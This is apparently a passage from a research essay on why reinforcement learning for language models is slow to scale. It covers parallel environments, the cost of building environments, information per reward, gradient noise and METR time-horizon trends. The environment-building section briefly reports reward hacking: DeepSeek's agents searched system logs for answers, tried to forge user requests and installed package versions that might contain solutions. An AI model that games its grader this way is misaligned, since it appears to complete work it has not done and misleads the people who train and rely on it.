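|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 10.2 hours | 13.4 hours |
| With other rollouts filling the waits | 8.3 hours | 8.4 hours |
| With spare rollouts as well | 7.7 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Asynchronous training | 6.1 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Asynchronous, with spare rollouts | 5.7 hours | 4.9 hours |

In these tests, ROLL Flash started 153 rollouts to collect 128, and the extra rollouts cut the time by 7 to 16 per cent. A simulation that started 432 rollouts to collect 256 had shown a much larger saving, with the time per step falling from 243 seconds to 45. This gap is a good reason to trust the measured times over those based on simulated delays.

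### Which environments can run faster

Adding copies produces more rollouts, but each rollout still takes as long as its environment needs. Environments differ greatly in what sets this pace:

| Environment | What sets its pace | What another copy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The policy's own generation | A program to check the answer |
| Code | The time to run commands and tests | Memory and some processor time |
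| Games and physics simulators | The computation for each simulated step | Room on a chip |
| Live websites | The site's response time and traffic limits | The owner's permission, or a replica |
| Laboratories, robots and people | Physical or human time | More equipment or more people |

In most code tasks, the environment takes up little of the time. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) measured four models working in sandboxes and found that running their commands took 1.9 to 3.5 per cent of the total time. Generating text took most of the rest. Tasks with programs that run for hours are an exception.

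Live websites are hard to use for RL training even though they respond quickly. RL needs thousands of attempts under stable conditions. *Agent World Model* (2026) notes that many services offer no public interface for software to use. Some owners object to agents altogether. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and has blocked most AI agents from its site. AI companies therefore train on replicas, which they can copy, reset and run as they like.

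Researchers cannot return a customer to an earlier state or speed up a cell culture. A hundred laboratories can run a hundred week-long experiments at once, but each still takes a week.

### How far copies speed up robot training

A graphics processor can apply the same physics calculation to thousands of simulated robots at once, so adding robots takes little extra time until the chip is full. *ReForge* (2026), which trains software to choose video quality, found a similar effect. One step of its simulator took about 4.5 milliseconds whether it ran 64 copies or 4,096.

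*Isaac Gym* (2021) trained robots with PPO on a single graphics processor and varied the number of copies:

| Task | Copies | Training time | Where the gain stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged walker | 256 → 8,192 | 1,000 → 100 seconds | 8,192 |
| Humanoid | 256 → 4,096 | 10,000 → 1,000 seconds | 4,096 |
| Shadow Hand, turning a cube | 256 → 16,384 | 50,000 → 3,000 seconds | 8,192 |

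The simulated Ant robot learned to run in 20 seconds with 4,096 copies in parallel. Together, the copies produced about 540,000 steps per second. At 60 steps per simulated second, that is two and a half hours of experience every second, but each copy was simulated at only about twice real speed. In the Shadow Hand test, 16,384 copies produced a total of 150,000 steps per second, so each ran at about a seventh of real speed. Nearly all of the speedup in these tests therefore came from using many copies rather than from simulating each one faster.

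The amount of data per update stayed the same, at about 131,000 steps for the fastest Ant runs. Each copy had to take 512 steps before an update when there were 256 copies, but only 16 when there were 8,192. The extra copies therefore shortened t, the time per update, but did not reduce the number of updates. The gain stopped when each copy took too few steps between updates. With 16,384 copies, each Ant moved for only eight steps, or 0.13 seconds, so the data contained very little about the consequences of its actions. The humanoid had the same problem beyond 4,096 copies, where it took longer to train and learned a worse gait, but it could walk even with 16,384 copies when each supplied twice as many steps.

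When the physics is more complex, fewer copies of the environment are enough to use up the chip's capacity. In *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, a simple pole-balancing task reached two million steps per second with 8,192 copies. Pushing a soft object reached 8,860 steps per second, and adding copies beyond about 512 did not increase the speed. Sharing a simulation can also limit what the copies do. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had to use one piece of ground for all its robots, so it placed every type of terrain side by side and moved each robot to the part it needed.

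Running more copies of the environment can also improve a policy's final performance. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, studied runs that stop improving too early. If PPO changes the policy a lot after one noisy round of data, the policy jumps around a good solution without settling on it. More copies give PPO more data per round and also keep the policy closer to its previous version.

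Beukman and colleagues tested this in Kinetix, a large family of two-dimensional physics puzzles. The standard setup stopped improving before ten billion steps. A larger run used 512 times as many copies of the environment, over a million in total, on 128 graphics processors, and its policy kept improving up to a trillion steps. But the larger run also made 32 times as many updates on each round of data, each from a batch 16 times as large. For a given amount of data, the extra copies therefore reduced the number of rounds much more than the number of updates.

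The result depends partly on how varied the tasks are. Nearly every copy in Kinetix had a different puzzle, so a million copies also meant a huge range of tasks. On the narrowest set of puzzles, about 65,000 copies seemed to be enough. Beukman and colleagues studied only tasks that give frequent rewards, and they leave open whether the result holds when success is rare.

### Building different environments

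Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, distinguish an environment from a task, which adds a prompt and a grader to the environment. For example, the environment might be a copy of a holiday-rental site, with a prompt to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates and a program that checks the answer. A replica of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one.

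The prices below come from their interviewees, except the one for a simple website replica, which comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | $20,000 |
| A simple website replica | about $20,000 |
| A close replica of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas and that more than 35 companies sell environments. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Even that would be small compared with computing costs. One projection put OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2026 at about $19 billion.

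Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* makes the same comparison for a single task. It assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per run, or $2,400 if a company uses the task in five runs. Mechanize sells environments and has an interest in high prices, but the arithmetic does show why a cheap task with a faulty grader may cost more than it saves.

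A large run also needs many tasks. Mechanize reports that a typical run uses each task only a couple of times. A run of 1,000 updates with 128 prompts each would then need 64,000 tasks, which would cost between $13 million and $128 million at the usual prices. Tasks also become too easy as the policy improves, so it needs harder ones. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees want the policy to succeed on a task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time at first, and one would drop a task once the policy succeeds about 70 per cent of the time.

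Quality control is a bigger obstacle than money. The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which the policy earns the reward without doing the task. DeepSeek's agents looked for answers in system logs, tried to forge user requests, and installed newer versions of software packages that might already contain the solution. Each trick requires a change to the environment or the grader, and one founder described many rounds of checking. Correct solutions can also fail. Yan and colleagues ran 500 known solutions under different conditions, and 15 passed under some conditions but failed under others, mostly because the tests needed the internet. Many engineers can build environments at the same time, but somebody has to check their work, which the founders named as the bottleneck.

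#### Environments written by AI

AI now does much of this building. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which one agent sets up the software, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem statement. At DeepSeek, agents prepare an environment inside a sandbox, the system saves the result as a snapshot, and an internal platform then checks the environment's quality. The system also deletes anything the agents left behind, so that the policy cannot find the answers there.

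This has quickly increased the number of environments. *SPADE* (2026) cites an earlier project whose researchers built 400 by hand. *EnvSched* (2026) lists automatic systems that produced 85 environments with 953 tasks and 191 environments with about 7,000 tasks. *Agent World Model* generated 1,000 environments and reports that DeepSeek made thousands for its open model V3.2. In one week of early 2026, DeepSeek's platform for training and testing used more than 155,000 different task workspaces. Published figures for other models are a weaker measure of variety. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports over 100,000 sandboxes for one model, but many may have been copies of the same tasks.

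Generating environments with a language model costs little. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four methods that turn existing terminal tasks into new ones, and each used 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments. At Mechanize's price of $15 per million tokens, that is about 40 cents per environment, hundreds of times less than a task from a human expert. *SPADE* also trains the model that designs environments alongside the policy, so that the tasks become harder as the policy improves. But an environment that passes an automatic check may still have flaws that a policy would learn to exploit over thousands of attempts. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many AI-written website copies are too buggy to be useful.

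Pretraining data was far easier to collect, because millions of people had already written the text for their own purposes and nobody had to write a grader for each page.

### Whether general ability needs slow contact with the world

AI-written environments work best where a program can check the result. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that most valuable work is not like this, and that even fully automated AI research would therefore not quickly produce an AI that is better than people at everything. His argument runs as follows:

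1. Models become good at what they can practise.
2. For most tasks, the available text describes the work but doesn't record anyone doing it. Code is the great exception, because the text is the work itself.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no relevant examples.
4. Simulation can't fill the gap. Researchers inside an AI company can't tell whether a model has improved at a task whose real results they never see. In markets, the results depend on what people turn out to want, and this information doesn't exist until they choose.
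5. AI companies must therefore put their models to work in the economy and learn from what happens, which is slow and expensive.

Reed compares current training on such tasks to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. The fourth step has the best evidence. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. If graders are this unreliable for code, they are probably worse at judging negotiation or management.

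Collecting data from real work involves two delays. A company must first get access to the work, which may take years, and then wait for results. Once a model has a million users, it can take part in a million pieces of work at the same time, so the data can arrive in parallel. The waits for results have to happen one after another only when each outcome takes long to appear and the policy must learn from one round before trying the next.

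Robotics offers the best evidence that simulation can replace much real-world data collection. *Isaac Gym* trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal in simulation in under 20 minutes, and the policy then walked over uneven ground on the real machine. The designers varied the friction and pushed the simulated robots at random so that the policy would cope with differences between simulation and reality. Some real data was still necessary because the simulation included a model of the real robot's motors, but a modest amount supported a vast amount of simulated practice. This approach relies on the laws of motion being well understood, and there are no comparable equations for predicting what customers will buy.

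Another reply is that a policy may not need to practise every task. A reader of Reed's essay suggests that ability might jump once training is broad enough, and that synthetic tasks and data from industries where AI is easy to deploy might provide that breadth. The reader admits that nobody knows how broad the training must be. *SPADE* cites several studies in which training on a wider range of checkable environments improved performance on other tasks.

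There is also evidence that skills transfer poorly. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested language models on simple algorithms in obscure programming languages and found that the models' reasoning was too closely tied to their training data, though those models are now well out of date. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees, who runs an environment company, likewise finds that mathematics tasks are easy to make but that training on them transfers less well to other abilities. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, and Khurram Javed agree with Reed about simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator and call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their company builds agents that learn from direct experience, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

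Even partial transfer from simulation would save a lot of time. Suppose a real trial takes a week and each round of trials depends on the last. A policy that had learned most of the skill in simulation and needed only 20 real rounds would take 20 weeks. A policy that needed 500 rounds would take almost ten years, however many trials ran in each round.

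## What longer tasks do to the cost of learning

Long tasks make each round of learning slow, and the policy may also learn less from them per unit of computation. If the grader marks each rollout only as a pass or a fail, a rollout of a million tokens yields one mark, the same as a rollout of a thousand.

### One bit per rollout

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, sets out this problem in his essay on the inefficiency of RL for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the policy succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

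−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This quantity is the entropy of the reward. At a success rate of 50 per cent it is exactly one bit, the maximum. At 10 per cent, a success is surprising and carries 3.32 bits, but it happens only one time in ten, and each failure carries just 0.15 bits. The average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 bits. At 1 per cent it falls to 0.08. The last column of the table gives the chance that all eight attempts in a GRPO group end the same way, in which case the group contributes nothing:

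| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per million tokens, 10,000-token rollouts | Bits per million tokens, million-token rollouts | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 47 | 0.47 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8 | 0.08 | 92% |

Ord bases the shorter length on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model whose first version wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem from the AIME mathematics contest. The longer length is a guess based on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens of input and output per task, and o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. Ord guesses that about a million of those tokens were output, which gives less than one bit per million generated tokens.

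Pretraining provides far more information per token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most a model can learn from each token. The figure drops to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and it is nearer 3 for most of training. As a rough check, Ord divides his estimate of the storage in GPT-4's weights, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens, and also gets 3 bits per token. At that rate, a token of pretraining text provides at least three million times as much information as a token in a million-token rollout with a pass-or-fail reward.

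All of this concerns the amount of computation. It adds no waiting by itself, because the extra rollouts can run side by side.

### Why few bits can be enough

The drop from 16 bits to 3 during pretraining narrows the gap by a factor of about five, which hardly matters when the gap is a factor of millions. Ord himself gives a better reply, that some bits are more valuable than others. It is nearly always worth knowing whether an attempt worked, while much of what a model learns in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

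In their mathematics runs, Wei and colleagues used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. The model began with an average score of 20 per cent across five tests and reached 40 per cent with batches of four rollouts. The whole run used 3,200 rollouts, so its rewards carried at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. With batches of 1,024, the rewards carried up to 256 times as much information, but the score rose only to 48 per cent. Some of the early gain probably came from learning to put answers in the format the grader required. But the model can't have learned much mathematics from 400 bytes, so it must already have had most of the skill, which RL made it use.

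A lab can also choose tasks of suitable difficulty, but this only partly offsets the effect of longer tasks. For the same runs, Wei and colleagues kept problems that a related model solved in one to four of five attempts. At success rates between 20 and 80 per cent, a reward carries at least 0.72 bits. Raising the success rate from 1 to 50 per cent gives 12 times as much information per rollout, but lengthening the rollout from 10,000 tokens to a million cuts the information per token a hundredfold. Careful selection also doesn't help much with the last stretch towards reliability, because a reward carries as little information at a 99 per cent success rate as at 1 per cent.

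Rewards can also carry more information than a pass or a fail. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory deliver 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. A critic, by contrast, learns from the rewards of earlier rollouts and applies what it learned to the individual steps of new ones, so it adds no outside information unless it has access to something hidden from the policy.

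Wei and colleagues tested this kind of better-informed critic by showing it the reference solution to each mathematics problem. At the last token of an answer, its predictions explained 97 per cent of the variation in rewards, against 53 per cent for an ordinary critic. Yet the policies trained with the two critics ended within 0.3 points of each other on the tests. The two critics were almost equally good near the start of an answer, and the reference solution helped mostly at the end, when the answer was about to be graded anyway.

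### How task length affects gradient noise

Information per token sets an upper limit on learning. The gradient noise scale describes actual training more closely, because it determines how many rollouts an update can usefully average. Wei and colleagues derived a limit on how the gradient noise scale grows with the horizon, measured here in actions (tokens, for a language model).

In a plain policy gradient, each action contributes a vector that points towards making that action more likely, and the rollout's contribution is the sum of these vectors multiplied by the reward. Given everything before it, each vector averages zero, so vectors from different actions don't reinforce each other on average and their mean squared lengths simply add up. If no action's mean squared length exceeds C and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of a rollout with n actions is at most C × n. Dividing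 by the squared length of the true gradient G gives

noise scale ≤ Cn / |G|² − 1.

A single reward raises or lowers the probability of all the actions in a rollout together, including those that didn't affect the outcome, and longer rollouts contain more such actions.

The formula gives only an upper limit, so the noise scale may grow in proportion to the horizon or more slowly. It also assumes that the true gradient does not shrink as tasks get longer. If the gradient does shrink, the noise scale could grow faster than the horizon. The proof does not cover GRPO's group average or the averaging over tokens that is common with language models.

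So the growth has to be measured, and Wei and colleagues did this in two simulated control tasks. In Pendulum the policy swings up a pole and balances it, and in HalfCheetah it makes a jointed figure run. These are GRPO's noise scales, in rollouts:

| Actions per rollout | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

When task length increased 40-fold, from 5 actions to 200, the noise scale rose 41-fold in Pendulum and 28-fold in HalfCheetah. The growth was very uneven. Going from 5 actions to 25 raised the noise scale 34-fold in Pendulum and 14-fold in HalfCheetah, while the further eightfold increase to 200 raised it only 1.2-fold and 2.1-fold. The figures show that longer tasks were noisier in both cases, but they don't establish a more exact relationship, such as noise growing in proportion to length.

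Across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, Wei and colleagues also looked for the batch size at which GRPO catches up with PPO. A critic reduces noise, so the noisier the task, the larger the batch GRPO should need to do without one. The table compares GRPO with PPO that relies heavily or lightly on its critic:

| Task | Against heavy use of the critic | Against light use |
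|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 rollouts | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | PPO still ahead at the largest batch |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead at the largest batch |
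| Mathematics, up to 4,096 tokens | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal tasks, up to 65,536 tokens | Not tested | Level at 2,048 |

The crossing point moves to larger batches as tasks get longer, apart from one odd result in HalfCheetah. The language-model runs fit the pattern too. In mathematics, GRPO gained nothing from batches above 1,024 rollouts. But in the terminal tasks, which last up to 64 turns, its test score rose from 29.1 per cent with 128 rollouts to 32.9 with 512 and 38.9 with 2,048, with no sign of levelling off.

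The two differ in more than length, though, because the terminal runs used another model and made 200 updates instead of 800, with a single run per setting. Wei and colleagues measured how noise changes with the horizon only in the control tasks, so for language models the effect is only inferred from which batch sizes worked best.

### More rollouts at once, at a much higher price

If noise does grow with length, longer tasks make RL easier to parallelise in one respect, since more rollouts can usefully feed each update. They also make each rollout slower and more expensive. Suppose the critical batch size is 8,000 rollouts for tasks of 10,000 tokens and grows in proportion to length, and that a run at the critical batch size takes 100 updates whatever the length. With synchronous training at 100 tokens per second and no other delays, these invented values give:

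| Tokens per rollout | Rollouts per update | Tokens generated in the run | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 8 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 800 billion | 28 hours |
| 1 million | 800,000 | 80 trillion | 11.6 days |

Each tenfold increase in task length multiplies the duration by ten and the tokens by a hundred, because there are ten times as many rollouts and each is ten times as long. At the $15 per million tokens that Mechanize assumed, two such increases raise the bill from $120,000 to $12 million and then to $1.2 billion. If noise grew more slowly than length, each increase would multiply the bill by between ten and a hundred.

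A company that can't pay for such batches can use smaller ones, but each update is then noisier, so the run needs more updates, one after another. With a tenth of the critical batch size on million-token tasks, the formula for K gives 550 updates instead of 100. The run then needs 44 trillion tokens, a saving of only 45 per cent, and takes at least 64 days.

Methods that extract more learning from each rollout become more valuable as tasks get longer. Generation already took about 80 per cent of the estimated chip time in Wei and colleagues' GRPO terminal runs. In the same study, the benefit of a critic outweighed its extra computation at small batch sizes, but at 2,048 rollouts GRPO, which has no critic, matched PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less computation. A critic therefore helps most when a lab can't generate enough rollouts, which is likely to be usual with very long tasks.

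### Whether progress has slowed

On this reasoning, AI progress ought to have slowed as labs moved to longer tasks. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) offered prize money for an explanation of why it apparently hadn't. He gave two reasons to expect a slowdown. First, the policy may have to work for days before anyone can tell whether the work is correct, so the reward signal per unit of computation falls. Second, labs had already increased RL computation by several powers of ten between GPT-4 and o3, and they could not immediately do so again.

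The usual measure of progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported time horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year.

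Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Progress on this measure has sped up.

The exact horizons are uncertain. The 95 per cent range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had to estimate how long people would need for many of them. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks, the new values mostly stayed within the old ranges. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed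 the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the trend as well as the horizons.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could explain some of the fast growth at short lengths, but not the nearly five doublings from o3's hour and a half to a working week, because difficulty does rise with length in that range.

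Agents do much worse on real work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that without help the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and that they failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference software. A model that completes week-long tasks half the time on METR's tests may therefore manage only three-hour tasks at about that rate inside a lab.

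In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a larger gap at 80 per cent success, where forecasts based on METR's trend are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. His comparison relies on converting another capability index into hours. The conversion may explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of 33 by itself. So Patel's premise holds for tasks that a program can check, but is much less certain for ordinary research work.

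### Possible explanations

One of the three answers Goedecke offers in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* is that labs waste less computation than they used to. He cites a story that the first GPT-4 run added up many small numbers in a format too imprecise for the job, and argues that fixing such mistakes could outweigh the extra computation that longer tasks need. Better methods have also helped. Asynchronous systems made runs two or three times as fast, and Wei and colleagues' critic cut the computation to a quarter in one comparison. But if task length doubles every 3.6 months, tasks become ten times as long each year. If tokens per task grew as fast and noise grew in proportion, computation would have to rise a hundredfold each year. A lab can fix each bug only once, and the published improvements are far too small to keep up with that growth.

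He also argues that people are bad at judging a model's intelligence once it is about as clever as they are, so a slowdown might go unnoticed. This is a weak objection to METR's main trend, which is based on completed tasks and how long people take to do them, but it is stronger where people must judge the work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

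Goedecke's remaining answer is that ability depends on traits besides intelligence. He thinks models failed long versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in a well-known Apple test because they would not attempt the hundreds of moves required. He suspects that training on longer tasks taught models to persist. He has no measurements, but the idea fits the 400-byte result well. Persistence is a simple habit that a pretrained model may already be capable of, so a modest number of rewards could bring it out. Teaching new knowledge through pass-or-fail rewards would take far more.

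Labs may also have avoided most of the cost by training on tasks much shorter than those their models can now complete. Ord guesses that o3 uses a million tokens on work that takes a person an hour and a half. If that rate is typical, a working week would take about 27 million tokens, or three days of uninterrupted generation at 100 tokens per second. A hundred synchronous updates on such tasks would take about ten months, nearly three doubling times. Newer models may need fewer tokens for the same work, but given the pace of progress, it's still unlikely that labs reached current capabilities mainly through long sequences of updates on week-long tasks.

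Training on short tasks could improve performance on long ones. Suppose a policy has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake at every step. If that chance is 1 per cent, the policy has even odds of completing 69 steps. Halving the chance doubles that to 138 steps, and the policy can learn to make fewer mistakes from short rollouts. Real tasks aren't this uniform. If they were, a policy that completes 46 per cent of three-hour tasks would complete 80 per cent of tasks lasting about 50 minutes. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The two figures may refer to different models, but the discrepancy suggests that agents fail many real tasks for reasons unrelated to length, and more reliable short steps would not prevent those failures.

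The case for denser rewards is weaker. Critics helped in Wei and colleagues' terminal runs only while batches were small, and leading labs rarely publish enough about their training to show what they reward. Larger models could help by succeeding more often at the start. Raising the initial success rate from 1 to 10 per cent would give almost six times as many bits per rollout and cut the noise scale about tenfold. But Wei and colleagues used one starting model per setting, so their runs can't test this. Greenblatt observed that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, together with large increases in RL, produced no very large jumps in 2025, which fits steady improvement from many sources better than improvement from a single decisive source.

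More computation surely explains part of the trend, and this part is the most likely to run out. When RL uses 1 per cent as much computation as pretraining, a lab can increase it tenfold and raise total computation by only 9 per cent. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. For this reason *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when RL took up a sizeable share of spending. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, but the prediction also covers 2027.

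Ord suggested in 2025 that RL's low information yield would leave models strong in the areas that labs train on and bring fewer gains elsewhere. This may already be happening. METR has since asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports, though they rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ord's explanation is possible, but a simpler one is that nobody has a reliable automatic grader for a research direction or a philosophical argument, so RL on such work has few trustworthy rewards to learn from, even when the task is short.

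## Whole training runs compared: updates, days and machines

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for both pretraining and RL on the Allen Institute for AI's open 32-billion-parameter model. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens took 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. After the first release, the institute continued its best RL run for 21 more days on 224 chips. This extra RL lasted almost half as long as pretraining but used only about 12 per cent as many chip-hours. Spread over 1,024 chips with no loss of efficiency, it would have taken less than five days.

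Several other RL runs help show whether so many chips could have been useful. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports two very long runs with a recipe called ScaleRL, one on an eight-billion-parameter model and one on Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 106-billion-parameter model on a single cluster. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's earlier training of a smaller model using contributors' machines around the world. *QUEST* (2026) describes a shorter run that trained an agent to do research with tools.

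| Run | Batch per update | Chips | Updates | Days | Time per update | Chip-hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 8 million tokens | 512, then 1,024 H100s | 690,000 (est.) | 44.5 | 6 seconds (est.) | 1.4 (est.) |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, extra RL | – | 224 H100s | – | 21 | – | – |
| ScaleRL, 8B model | 2,048 rollouts | 80 GB200s (est.) | 7,400 | 52 (est.) | 10 minutes (est.) | 13.5 |
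| ScaleRL, Llama 4 Scout | – | 80 GB200s (est.) | 7,100 | 26 (est.) | 5 minutes (est.) | 7 |
| INTELLECT-3, RL | 4,096 rollouts | 480 H200s | – | – | 25 minutes | 200 |
| INTELLECT-2, RL | 512 rollouts | One cluster and contributors' machines | – | under 14 | 3 minutes (est.) | – |
| *QUEST*, RL | 128 rollouts (est.) | 32 H100s | 320 | – | – | – |

The estimates are calculations from other published figures. Those for ScaleRL assume that the longest runs used 80 chips, the number the paper gives for a single run. If they used more, the days and the time per update would be lower, but the chip-hours per update would stay the same. The batch of 2,048 is very probably 2,048 rollouts, because the paper compares it with a batch of 768 rollouts, although it once describes the 2,048 as prompts.

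### Why the RL updates took so long

An update in the longer ScaleRL run took about a hundred times as long as one in Olmo 3's pretraining. It used roughly ten times as many chip-hours, and the cluster had about a twelfth as many chips. These two factors account for the whole gap, with no need for a serial limit. (The comparison is rough because the chips are of different generations.)

The rollout lengths also suggest that both runs could have gone faster with more chips, unless generation was much slower than 100 tokens per second. ScaleRL capped rollouts at about 14,000 tokens, which would take 140 seconds to generate at that speed, compared with an estimated ten minutes per update. Waiting for a rollout of that length at each of the 7,400 updates would have taken 12 of the run's estimated 52 days. INTELLECT-3's longest rollouts, at about 65,000 tokens, would take 11 minutes at the same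 speed, compared with 25 minutes per update.

Better software can also shorten training considerably. Ettinger and colleagues first trained their seven-billion-parameter model with RL in about 15 days. When they repeated the run on newer infrastructure, which updates the weights mid-rollout, they reached similar performance in six days. Senghaas and colleagues found that each step took more than twice as long without such updates. Even with the newer system, the trainer for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model spent 75 per cent of its time waiting for data, although 160 of the 224 chips were generating rollouts.

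INTELLECT-3 also allows a rough comparison of supervised training and RL on one model. Before RL, Senghaas and colleagues trained it on about 217 billion tokens of worked examples at 33 million tokens per update, or about 6,600 updates. At 25 minutes each, these would have taken 114 days, but the whole project, including RL and many tests, took two months. The supervised updates must therefore have averaged less than 14 minutes, and probably far less.

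### What thousands of RL updates achieve

ScaleRL's runs show how the benefit of further updates changes over a long run. *The Art of Scaling* describes the score R after C chip-hours with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^β).

The score is the share of correct answers on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training. R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling it approaches. The run has made half its eventual gain when C reaches C_mid, and β sets how steeply the curve rises.

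For the eight-billion-parameter model, the researchers fitted this curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours, and it closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000. A power law, the usual curve for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100 per cent when fitted to the same half of the run, but the scores were levelling off near 65. For Scout, the curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours correctly predicted the scores up to 45,000. A lab that trusts such a fit can judge a run long before it ends.

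These are the fitted values for several settings, together with the share of the total gain that each implies after 5,000 chip-hours:

| Setting | C_mid (chip-hours) | β | Ceiling | Gain reached by 5,000 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 rollouts per update | 2,818 | 1.77 | 60.5% | 73% |
| 768 rollouts per update | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% | 79% |
| 2,048 rollouts per update | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% | 21% |
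| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% | 57% |

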